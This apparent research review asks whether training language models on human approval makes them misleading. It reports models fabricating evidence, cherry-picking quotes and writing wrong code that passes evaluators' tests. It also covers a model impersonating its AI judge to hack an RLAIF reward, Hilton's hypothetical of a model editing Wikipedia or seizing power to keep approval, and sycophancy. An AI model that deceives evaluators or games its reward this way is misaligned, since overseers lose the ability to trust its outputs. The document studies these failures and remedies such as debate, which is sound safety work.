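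Hou and colleagues had four AI judges compare the same SciArena answers that human researchers had voted on. The judges saw the answers but not the cited papers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a one-standard-deviation lead in each feature changed an answer's chance of winning. Estimates marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Judge | Citation diversity | Number of citations | Length | Unique content |
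|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

All four judges rewarded diverse citations more than the researchers did, but they disagreed about how to score the number of citations. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a reward model, penalized extra citations far more than people did. So a reward model doesn't always learn that more citations are better, and it can exaggerate a mild human dislike of extra ones, although Skywork's developers didn't train it on these votes.

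On ResearchQA, people penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, but none of the AI judges did so significantly. The judges did respond when Hou and colleagues altered only the reference lists. Scrambling the words in titles or giving wrong publication years made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose an answer. Swapping web addresses between references lowered that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. Swapped links would lead readers to the wrong papers, but the judges couldn't open links and mostly reacted to references that looked wrong.

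Earlier tests of AI judges gave mixed results. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reported that adding fake references, formatted as quotations or books, strongly influenced most of the judges it tested. But in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), researchers added reference lists to the ends of answers, including some tailored to what GPT-4 would say, and GPT-4o mini often called the lists unnecessary and lowered the score. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studied a slightly different task, in which models read conflicting web pages and answered a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored whether it contained scientific references.

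A newer test suggests that the form of citations matters a great deal. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) took answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page, and added source titles, citation markers and similar features to a copy of each. The content was otherwise the same, so the correct verdict was always a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Adding only source labels had a strong effect, while extra length or unlabeled evidence did not explain the preference. When the judges gave reasons, they often described the cited version as better supported or easier to verify, though it contained nothing new.

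Citations swayed the same judges mainly when little else separated the answers. When one answer was wrong, the judges chose the correct one at least 93% of the time, whichever answer had the citations. In another set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a step in the reasoning. Two human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 and Claude, with an ordinary prompt, chose the complete answer almost every time.

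That is less reassuring for training than for grading, because a system that samples many answers to one question will often produce several that are about equally good. Telling the judges to ignore citations stopped them from rewarding citations, but it also made them reward fuller reasoning less often. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude declared a tie in 28.5% of the comparisons that included an incomplete answer. Under the strictest prompt, which Zhao, Wang and Chen included as a stress test, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time.

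The evidence on confident tone is older. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested AI judges on answers with epistemic markers, phrases that signal how sure the writer is. The researchers added these phrases without changing whether the answers were correct. Most judges marked down answers that contained them, especially those expressing doubt. The effect was smaller in larger models, so current judges may be less affected, though the confident hints in the 2026 search-agent experiments still swayed the models that received them. A judge with this bias would score a flat assertion higher than the same claim with an honest caveat.

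## Whether training for human approval makes models more misleading

The WebGPT paper's warning about cherry-picked references is one case of a broader worry about training models for human approval. If evaluators sometimes approve of answers for reasons other than their truth, such as how well researched they look, a model trained hard for approval may improve more at winning it than at answering correctly. These votes do little harm if they only decide which system ranks higher, but training on them affects every later answer.

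### How approval and truth come apart

A simplified calculation shows what this worry requires. Suppose an evaluator's approval of an answer is the sum of how true the answer is, T, and everything else that makes it persuasive, P, such as its tone or its choice of quotes. A system writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest approval, as WebGPT did with best-of-64. If T and P vary independently from answer to answer, each following a bell curve, the gain in approval divides between them according to how much each one varies:

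share of the gain that is truth = var(T) / (var(T) + var(P)).

If truth and persuasiveness vary equally, half of any gain in approval is a gain in truth. If persuasiveness has three times the standard deviation of truth, only a tenth of the gain is. The answers still become truer, but anyone who measures progress by approval will overestimate it, and sampling more answers increases the overestimate.

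For the answers to become less true, persuasive answers would have to be less true on average, as they might be if leaving out a caveat makes an answer more convincing. If c is the covariance of T and P, the share becomes

(var(T) + c) / (var(T) + var(P) + 2c),

which is negative when c is below −var(T). That can happen only if persuasiveness varies more than truth does.

Nakano and colleagues expected the problem to get worse with harder questions and more capable models. Hard questions make it difficult for evaluators to tell whether an answer is true, so their approval depends less on truth. More capable models can probably write a wider range of persuasive answers. But they also know more, which gives evaluators truer answers to choose from, and the calculation doesn't show which effect is larger.

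### Why the reward is at fault

This is a case of reward misspecification, in which the training objective gives high scores to behavior its designers didn't want. If the reward model scores one-sided quotes higher because labelers prefer them, it is working as trained.

A model can also go wrong under a correct objective by learning a habit that happened to earn high scores in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Suppose labelers never fell for bad evidence, but the reliable pages for WebGPT's training questions were usually long. The model might learn to quote long pages and then fail on questions where the long pages are unreliable. Training on more varied questions would correct this habit, because labelers would mark those failures down. But if labelers kept rewarding one-sided quoting, further training would make it more common.

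In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton similarly separates the task of building an objective under which a model almost never fails on its training questions from the task of keeping its behavior good on different ones. OpenAI explained WebGPT's bad answers on TruthfulQA by saying that the questions were unlike those in training, which falls under the second task. Cherry-picking to please labelers would be a flaw in the objective, so it could happen on ordinary ELI5 questions too.

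Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the score used in training, which usually comes from a reward model. Some models exploit only the training score. One summarizing system learned to write summaries that scored well on an automatic measure but that any reader could see were barely readable. Exploiting people's errors is harder for a model, but when it succeeds, the people who check its work tend to approve the result.

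### Editing Wikipedia to create a reference

Nakano and colleagues gave an extreme example of such an exploit, in which a model edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. WebGPT couldn't do this because it had no access to web forms. They thought reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if a model stumbled on it, even if no human demonstrator had ever done it.

Such an edit would have passed WebGPT's checks, and a labeler who looked up the quote would have found it on Wikipedia. A model trained only to imitate honest demonstrators would almost never try this, but reinforcement learning could make it common after one attempt happened to be rewarded.

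Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT's web access very low. The model could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and they judged it far from capable of getting around those limits. But they wanted developers to provide stronger evidence that web access is safe as models become more capable, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which give a system a chance to misbehave under observation, to catch exploitative behavior early.

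In an interview he gave while still at OpenAI, Hilton took the same example further. He imagined a web-searching "GPT-10" that its developers had accidentally trained to trick them. It might edit the Wikipedia page it was going to cite. If they prevented that, it might break into Wikipedia's servers and change the page there. His longer-term concern was that the most reliable way to keep tricking people would be to acquire power. He gave the deliberately contrived example of a system that locks its user in prison to make sure it still gets a thumbs up.

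Hilton's scenario assumes much more than a flawed reward. A flawed reward makes training favor convincing references, but it doesn't by itself give a model a plan for securing future approval. The model would also have to pursue approval outside training and be able to act on a long plan. The four-premise argument for cherry-picking relies on neither assumption, so finding that models cherry-pick would be only weak evidence for the scenario.

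### Hilton's case for practice

Hilton told the interviewer that most of the benefit of WebGPT was practice. In his post, he predicted that optimizing human judgments would do much to make language models truthful in the short term, but he saw signs of this approach breaking down with WebGPT. He thought developers would soon want AI systems to help evaluators.

His goal for the following few years was a text assistant whose unhedged claims would be free of negligent falsehoods 99.9% of the time in ordinary use. He also wanted 90% of AI researchers to be unable to get such a falsehood out of it within ten messages. He believed that future models could reach this without any fundamental insight, using WebGPT's methods, some form of debate between AI systems, and adversarial training, which trains a model on tasks chosen to make it fail.

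Training on labelers' approval alone could hardly eliminate the one-in-a-thousand errors that Hilton wanted to eliminate. OpenAI's labelers had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations even with references beside the answer, so they would miss many of these errors.

One reader worried in the comments that obvious methods would produce honest answers to the great majority of questions people ask, and that researchers would then call the alignment problem "98% solved". This reader thought nearly all of the problem lay in the small share of questions least like the training data. Hilton agreed that this misreading was possible, and that the value of the work could depend on avoiding it. He thought adversarial training would address the harder questions, but the reader was unconvinced that more labeled examples would help with situations no one had yet seen.

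Another reader suggested that methods for making weak systems truthful might stop working on smarter ones, much as children stop believing in Santa when they grow up. The reader also questioned Hilton's hope of catching misalignment early, since current systems might already be misaligned by default. Hilton replied that he meant dangerous kinds of misalignment, such as deliberate deception to win approval, and that he hadn't seen clear signs of these in the language models of the time. He agreed that his proposal would be less useful if capabilities jumped suddenly, because researchers would be less likely to notice such signs before it was too late.

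Hilton also answered the concern that work like WebGPT encourages developers to let AI systems act on the outside world. He argued that restrictions strict enough to improve safety would greatly hinder research, and that it was better for risks to surface while the stakes were low. But he wanted researchers to think carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects, which would include editing Wikipedia.

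### Testing approval against correctness

Wen and colleagues looked for a subtler kind of deception than the one Hilton described. They asked whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. They call this "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended by the developers". The term doesn't imply anything about what the model intends.

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known correct answers. QuALITY is a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems, each with about 34 tests that a correct program must pass. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, first to imitate good examples and then with reinforcement learning.

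For the reading questions, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgments of earlier arguments about such questions, and a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. On that public site, users compare two anonymous models. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program received full reward if it passed the two easiest APPS tests. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' ratings, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators and higher than the 0.49 between actual correctness and the ratings.

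Thirty-five Upwork freelancers judged the reading answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The freelancers had the passage but only three minutes per question, enough to read about a fifth of it at an ordinary speed. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

The table shows percentages before and after RLHF, except in the approval column, which shows the change in percentage points. The last column is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair.

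| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely improved in two of them and fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points for reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programming. In the task-specific setup, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

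Wen and colleagues found that neither a few gullible evaluators nor a drop in effort explained the result. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific reading setup, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming. The increases were statistically significant, though only just in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. In a control run, the researchers trained the model on actual correctness instead. It then gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often.

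*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats these results as a case of misspecified reward. In its account, a persuasive style is the best response to the reward the model actually receives, and the model jumps to that style instead of moving gradually toward the intended behavior and stopping short.

### Convincing evidence for wrong answers

Wen and colleagues worked out how the trained models misled evaluators partly from the evaluators' written comments. On one reading question, about what redirecting funds toward open-access journals would do, the model wrongly answered both before and after RLHF that publishers' funds would increase. Before training, it gave a general argument about savings and extra submissions. After training, it produced passages formatted as quotations, with figures for how much open access would add to the British, American and Australian economies.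 Wen and colleagues say the model made up this evidence. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason, though even real figures of that kind would not have shown what would happen to publishers' income.

The models also cherry-picked fragments of the real passage to support wrong answers, which made those answers hard to judge even for evaluators who checked the evidence against the text. WebGPT's Quote command would have blocked the invented statistics but not the selective fragments. Wen and colleagues give examples of both but do not count them. The models already fabricated evidence before RLHF, though less convincingly. The study therefore shows that people believed the models' wrong arguments more often after training, but not that training made cherry-picking more common.

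The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, a model might start by arguing for one option and end by arguing for the other, which exposed its mistake. Afterward, it argued for the same option throughout, and its errors about cause and effect were harder to spot.

In programming, the trained model's incorrect programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full APPS tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained model's failed the evaluator's tests.

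Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier research, it had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write bad code when it saw a trigger. It did little better than guessing on the RLHF models. Wen and colleagues also warn developers against relying on spot checks, since the same answers could mislead developers too.

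The researchers acknowledge that they studied only two tasks and didn't vary the evaluators' skill, and that right-or-wrong verdicts may be easier to exploit than more detailed feedback.

### Faults in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025 and later part of the ICLR 2026 blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the original study used ordinary RLHF. They had planned to extend the study using feedback from AI systems, and found problems in its published code.

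In both reading setups, the training code cut each passage to roughly its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, so the best way to raise its reward was to guess and argue persuasively for the guess.

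The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they couldn't check whether the argument was true to the text. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the passages, so it could learn little beyond what a convincing argument sounds like. The general one was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

In the programming experiment, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

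They reran one of the three setups, reading with the general reward. With the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The pre-RLHF checkpoint that Wen and colleagues published already answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the answering model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. In the original study, accuracy had stayed around 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

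When Chandna and colleagues hid most of the passage again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to guessing, as expected. However, the original pattern, in which the reward rose as accuracy fell, did not return. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information. This run contradicts that explanation, because the information was missing and the pattern still didn't appear. They didn't test the new model and the new prompts separately, so it isn't clear which made the difference. They argue that, either way, a result that disappears after such modest changes is fragile.

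The new prompts also indicated to the reward model which quotes matched the passage word for word. This would have made invented quotes stand out, which may have reduced the incentive to make up evidence. The change is sensible, but it means the rerun tested better supervision as well as repaired code.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say deployed products that optimized for users' feedback have already done so. They consider feedback from paid annotators importantly different. They describe their evidence as incomplete, partly because each run took eight specialized processors about three days. They also didn't repeat the human study, so no one knows how often people would believe the repaired model's wrong answers.

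The original team replied in a section of the critics' first post that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, meant to simulate imperfect supervision. They said they had never prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception, or explicitly rewarded deception. They said they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time can't check long articles either. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length texts. They stood by their claim but accepted that what counts as "intentional" is a matter of degree.

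The defense is stronger for the reward model than for the answering model. Evaluators often can't see everything relevant to an answer, but a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to hide most of the text from the answering model. Wen and colleagues also described their setup as a standard RLHF pipeline, and the critics say that the paper never mentions either restriction. The control run scored answers against a key, which didn't require the passage, so it couldn't have revealed that the reward models lacked it.

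As in the disputed setup, WebGPT's reward model didn't receive the pages behind an answer. But WebGPT's answering model could read those pages, and its reward model received genuine quotes from them. The reading experiments therefore show what can happen when neither model has access to the facts, a more extreme situation than WebGPT's. The critique weakens the programming result less, but the reward there came from two automatic tests, not from anyone's approval. That result shows that a model trained to pass the checks people tend to use can pass them with wrong programs.

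### Rewarding persuasion directly

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) deliberately used persuasion as the reward in a much larger experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults in conversations of up to ten turns. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in people's agreement with a statement, compared with a control group. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

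One of their methods closely resembles best-of-n in WebGPT. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system wrote 12 replies (20 in a later study) and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. They compared this with fine-tuning a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table gives the effects in percentage points on two Llama models, and the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained differently after the initial stage.

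| Change | Persuasion | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Selecting for persuasion made the Llama models more persuasive and less accurate. This fits the concern that training for human approval makes models more misleading when persuasive answers tend to be less true. The loss of accuracy was small. The difference between the GPT-4o versions is far larger, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed, so training for approval may or may not be the cause.

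The reward model helped less with models that companies had already trained extensively, adding about 0.6 points of persuasion on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. This fits the earlier calculation, in which selection can only exploit features that vary among the answers.

Information persuaded people most. A prompt telling the model to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade, and it was also more persuasive than prompts to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But models were less accurate when they made more claims. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other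 prompts.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, after accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that more false claims were associated with more persuasion. False claims may therefore be a byproduct of producing so much information. An evaluator who rewards detailed, evidence-filled answers could encourage errors without preferring any particular error. Stricter fact-checking might then remove many of the errors without making the answers much less persuasive.

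The results are mixed on whether capable models make the problem worse. Among open models that the researchers trained identically, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Among commercial models, more than 30% of the claims by the very large GPT-4.5 were inaccurate in one study, about the same as for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for the much older GPT-3.5. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

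WebGPT's labelers compared two answers to someone else's question, while participants in the political persuasion experiment were the targets of the argument. A model that changes people's minds doesn't necessarily win their approval, so the experiment is more direct evidence about optimizing for persuasion than for approval. The loss of accuracy in that experiment also depended heavily on the model and the method.

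### When people prefer agreement

Evaluators may also prefer sycophantic answers, which tell people what they already believe or want to hear. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues (2023) analyzed preference data collected by Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing against models of such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

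This supports the general claim about approval more directly than the reading experiments do, because the bias was present in real preference data and didn't depend on missing passages. It is weaker evidence that the resulting models mislead people. Wen and colleagues point out that Sharma and colleagues explicitly told the model to deceive the participants in their human studies.

Researchers have since reported related failures. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites work from 2025 in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time and endorsed either side of a moral conflict depending on whose account they heard. These findings show that trained models are often agreeable, but they don't isolate training for approval as the cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which a bias in preference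 data passes into the reward and then into the model's behavior.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o so flattering that it was unreliable. Staff could notice and reverse the problem partly because the flattery was obvious. A model that supported users' beliefs with real but one-sided references would be harder to detect.

Bias toward answers that agree with the asker probably mattered less for WebGPT, because its labelers judged answers to questions that strangers had asked on Reddit. A labeler who thinks the moon landing happened may mark down an answer that tells someone else it was faked. The bias would matter more if OpenAI trained on ratings from the people who asked the questions, since someone who asks why the government faked the moon landing may well approve of an answer that accepts the premise.

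## Ways to keep evaluators from being persuaded by one-sided evidence

Evaluators can approve of a bad answer for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. Suppose someone asks whether a herbal supplement helps people sleep. In this invented example, two small trials found that it does, and a much larger one found no effect. An answer that says yes could mislead an evaluator in three ways:

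- **Unsupported citation.** The answer cites a page about the herb's history that doesn't mention sleep.
- **Wrong source.** The answer accurately repeats a seller's page, but the page misreports the research.
- **Omitted evidence.** The answer quotes the two small trials accurately and leaves out the large one.

The cherry-picking that Nakano and colleagues warned about is omitted evidence.

### Checking citations automatically

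An AI model can check a citation by comparing a sentence with the passage it cites. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, tested this method at TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology. Teams entered 45 systems that answered questions from Bing's search logs and cited passages for their sentences. GPT-4o and human judges rated whether the first passage cited for each sentence supported it fully, partly or not at all.

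On 22 questions, people rated 6,742 citations from scratch and gave the same rating as GPT-4o 56% of the time. On 14 other questions, they saw GPT-4o's rating before giving their own, and they agreed with it on 72% of 4,165 citations. If people and GPT-4o had assigned their ratings at random, using each rating as often as they actually did, they would have agreed about a third of the time.

The higher figure may reflect people deferring to GPT-4o, since someone who can't decide between partial support and none can easily accept the rating on the screen. Cases that GPT-4o rated as partial support and people rated as no support fell from 15.1% to 8.5%, while cases that GPT-4o rated as full support and people rated as no support stayed at about 6%. People seem to have accepted more of the borderline ratings but still rejected what they saw as blatant errors.

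GPT-4o's ratings may also have helped. People working from scratch sometimes missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and a rating that contradicted their own could have made them look again. The two sets of questions may also have differed in difficulty. An experiment that included some deliberately wrong ratings could separate deference to the ratings from help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people overseeing an AI system that is usually right and concluded that giving them meaningful help is difficult.

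Thakur and colleagues also had another person re-rate 537 citations where GPT-4o and the original judges had disagreed. This person agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original judges about a third of the time. Human ratings are therefore an imperfect standard for testing a checker. But the sample contained only disagreements, so it couldn't reveal GPT-4o mistakes that people had accepted.

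GPT-4o was more lenient than the original judges. When people worked from scratch, they found no support in about 35% of citations, and GPT-4o rated about 60% of those as at least partial support. In one error, it rated a passage as partial support for a sentence when the passage shared the sentence's theme but supported none of its content.

GPT-4o and the judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order by the share of citations that gave support, with a rank correlation of 0.88. For individual answers, the correlation was only 0.47. A checker like this may be good enough to compare products, but it is much less reliable for training, which depends on scores for individual answers.

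In the supplement example, a good checker would catch the page about the herb's history. It would pass the seller's page, because the answer repeats the claims on that page. It would also pass the quotes from the two small trials, because it never receives the large trial.

### Rewarding accurate citations

Developers can also use a checker's scores as part of the reward for a search or research agent. Some rewards don't take citations into account. In *DeepResearcher* (2025), an agent receives −1 if its output has the wrong format and otherwise a score for how closely the words of its answer match a reference answer, so citing a good source doesn't increase its reward.

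*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward that does include citations, for an agent that writes long research answers. A program splits an answer into claims and looks up the passages cited for each one. The format score is the share of cited passages that exist in the agent's records, so an answer that cites four passages, one of them invented, scores 0.75. An AI judge then gives each claim a recall score:

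- If the claim has citations, it scores 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited passages together support it fully, partly or not at all.
- If it has no citation, it scores 1 if the judge thinks it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.

The judge also scores precision, which discourages the agent from adding irrelevant citations. The reward combines recall and precision into a single measure and adds the format score with a fixed weight.

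The citation formula covers only passages that the agent cited, so an answer that says the supplement works and cites the two small trials could receive full marks even if the agent had read the large trial and ignored it. *DR Tulu* also trains the agent on rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. An answer that omitted the large trial would lose points under a rubric that mentioned it, but whoever wrote the rubric would have to know about the trial.

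In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), agents receive a reward for well-grounded, well-connected evidence only when their final answer is correct. An agent that reaches a wrong answer by relying on the seller's page or leaving out the large trial gets no reward for its evidence, however accurately it cites its sources. The method needs questions with known short answers, and a question on which the evidence is disputed doesn't have one. The researchers report that their agents also did well on open-ended research tasks, but the reward came from questions with an answer key.

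Agents may be able to game these rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training research agents, instructs an AI judge to accept a citation as relevant if it supports "some key points" of a statement. If a developer used this test as a reward, a sentence that was half supported and half invented could pass. Under the recall rule in *DR Tulu*, an agent might gain by wording claims so vaguely that they seem not to need a citation. Both possibilities are inferred from the rules, and the researchers did not report either behavior.

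Models have learned to game AI judges in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Google DeepMind model to solve problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The reward rose, but accuracy eventually fell. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions included text that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A citation judge also reads text written by the model it is scoring, so it could be vulnerable in the same way.

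### How debate would handle a disputed question

Nakano and colleagues suggested using debate to counter cherry-picking, by training models to find evidence both for and against a claim. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

In a debate about the supplement, one model would argue that it helps people sleep and another that it doesn't. After searching the web, the first would quote the two small trials and the second the large one. In the next round, the first might point out that the large trial used half the usual dose. The second might then quote a passage showing that neither small trial had a placebo group. An evaluator would read the exchange and choose a side, and training would reward the winner.

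WebGPT faced no penalty for leaving out the large trial, because no one in the process had a reason to mention it. In a debate, the opponent can win by finding that trial. The opponent could also point out that the page about the herb's history doesn't cover sleep, or find the study that the seller misreported.

Debate depends on the opponent finding the evidence and the evaluator recognizing its importance. Irving and colleagues assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If that is false for some questions, training would reward whichever side is better at misleading the evaluator. Debate also needs an evaluator willing to say that a question is unsettled, because a forced choice between yes and no could reward a confident answer when the evidence supports neither.

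### When opposing arguments help people

The first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each wrote at most 500 characters and chose up to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer.

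The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw both writers' extracts, and some saw the story, the extracts and the arguments. Judges did best with the extracts but no arguments and worst with only the story, so the arguments gave no clear benefit. Judges who said in a later survey that they had read the extracts were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

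This result is encouraging for anyone worried about cherry-picking, because seeing both sets of extracts helped judges find the right answer even though each writer had picked extracts to help one side. However, clicking an extract took the judge to that part of the story, so the extracts may have helped mainly by saving time. The arguments may not have helped because the writers worked separately and couldn't answer each other, but adding a second turn didn't significantly help either when the same team tried it.

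*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judges. Two copies of an AI model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quote as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes.

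For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the correct one of two answers.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 88% is close to the 89% that people achieved on similar questions when they could read the story.

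Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive with best-of-n, the method OpenAI used for WebGPT. A model that hadn't read the story picked the most convincing of up to 16 arguments. More persuasive advisers made AI judges less accurate, because the advisers improved more when arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right only half the time. In debates, greater persuasiveness made the judges more accurate, because the side with the correct answer gained more.

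This is the best evidence that an opponent can reverse the effect of selecting for approval. It applies mainly to omitted evidence, because the experiment removed the other problems. The story was true by definition, so no sources were wrong, and the program exposed invented quotes. Khan and colleagues say that without verified evidence, a debater could make up an alternative story and the judge could not detect it.

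When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the debater defending the correct answer had argued weakly, usually by quoting the wrong passages. A debater searching the web would have far more to look through than one short story. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work with a larger body of evidence, such as the published research on a scientific question.

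Debate has also helped people judge real claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI models. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after a session with a single AI adviser.

### When debate fails

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without giving the debaters a text hidden from the judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The 507 participants were non-experts, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

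Among people who answered a question before and after seeing a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who heard a single adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but guessing would have given 50%. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people, so the margin of error around 57.6% is about 10 points. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but judges who saw one were still far less reliable than judges who had verified quotes from a story.

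Combining people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the debate with each other made no difference.

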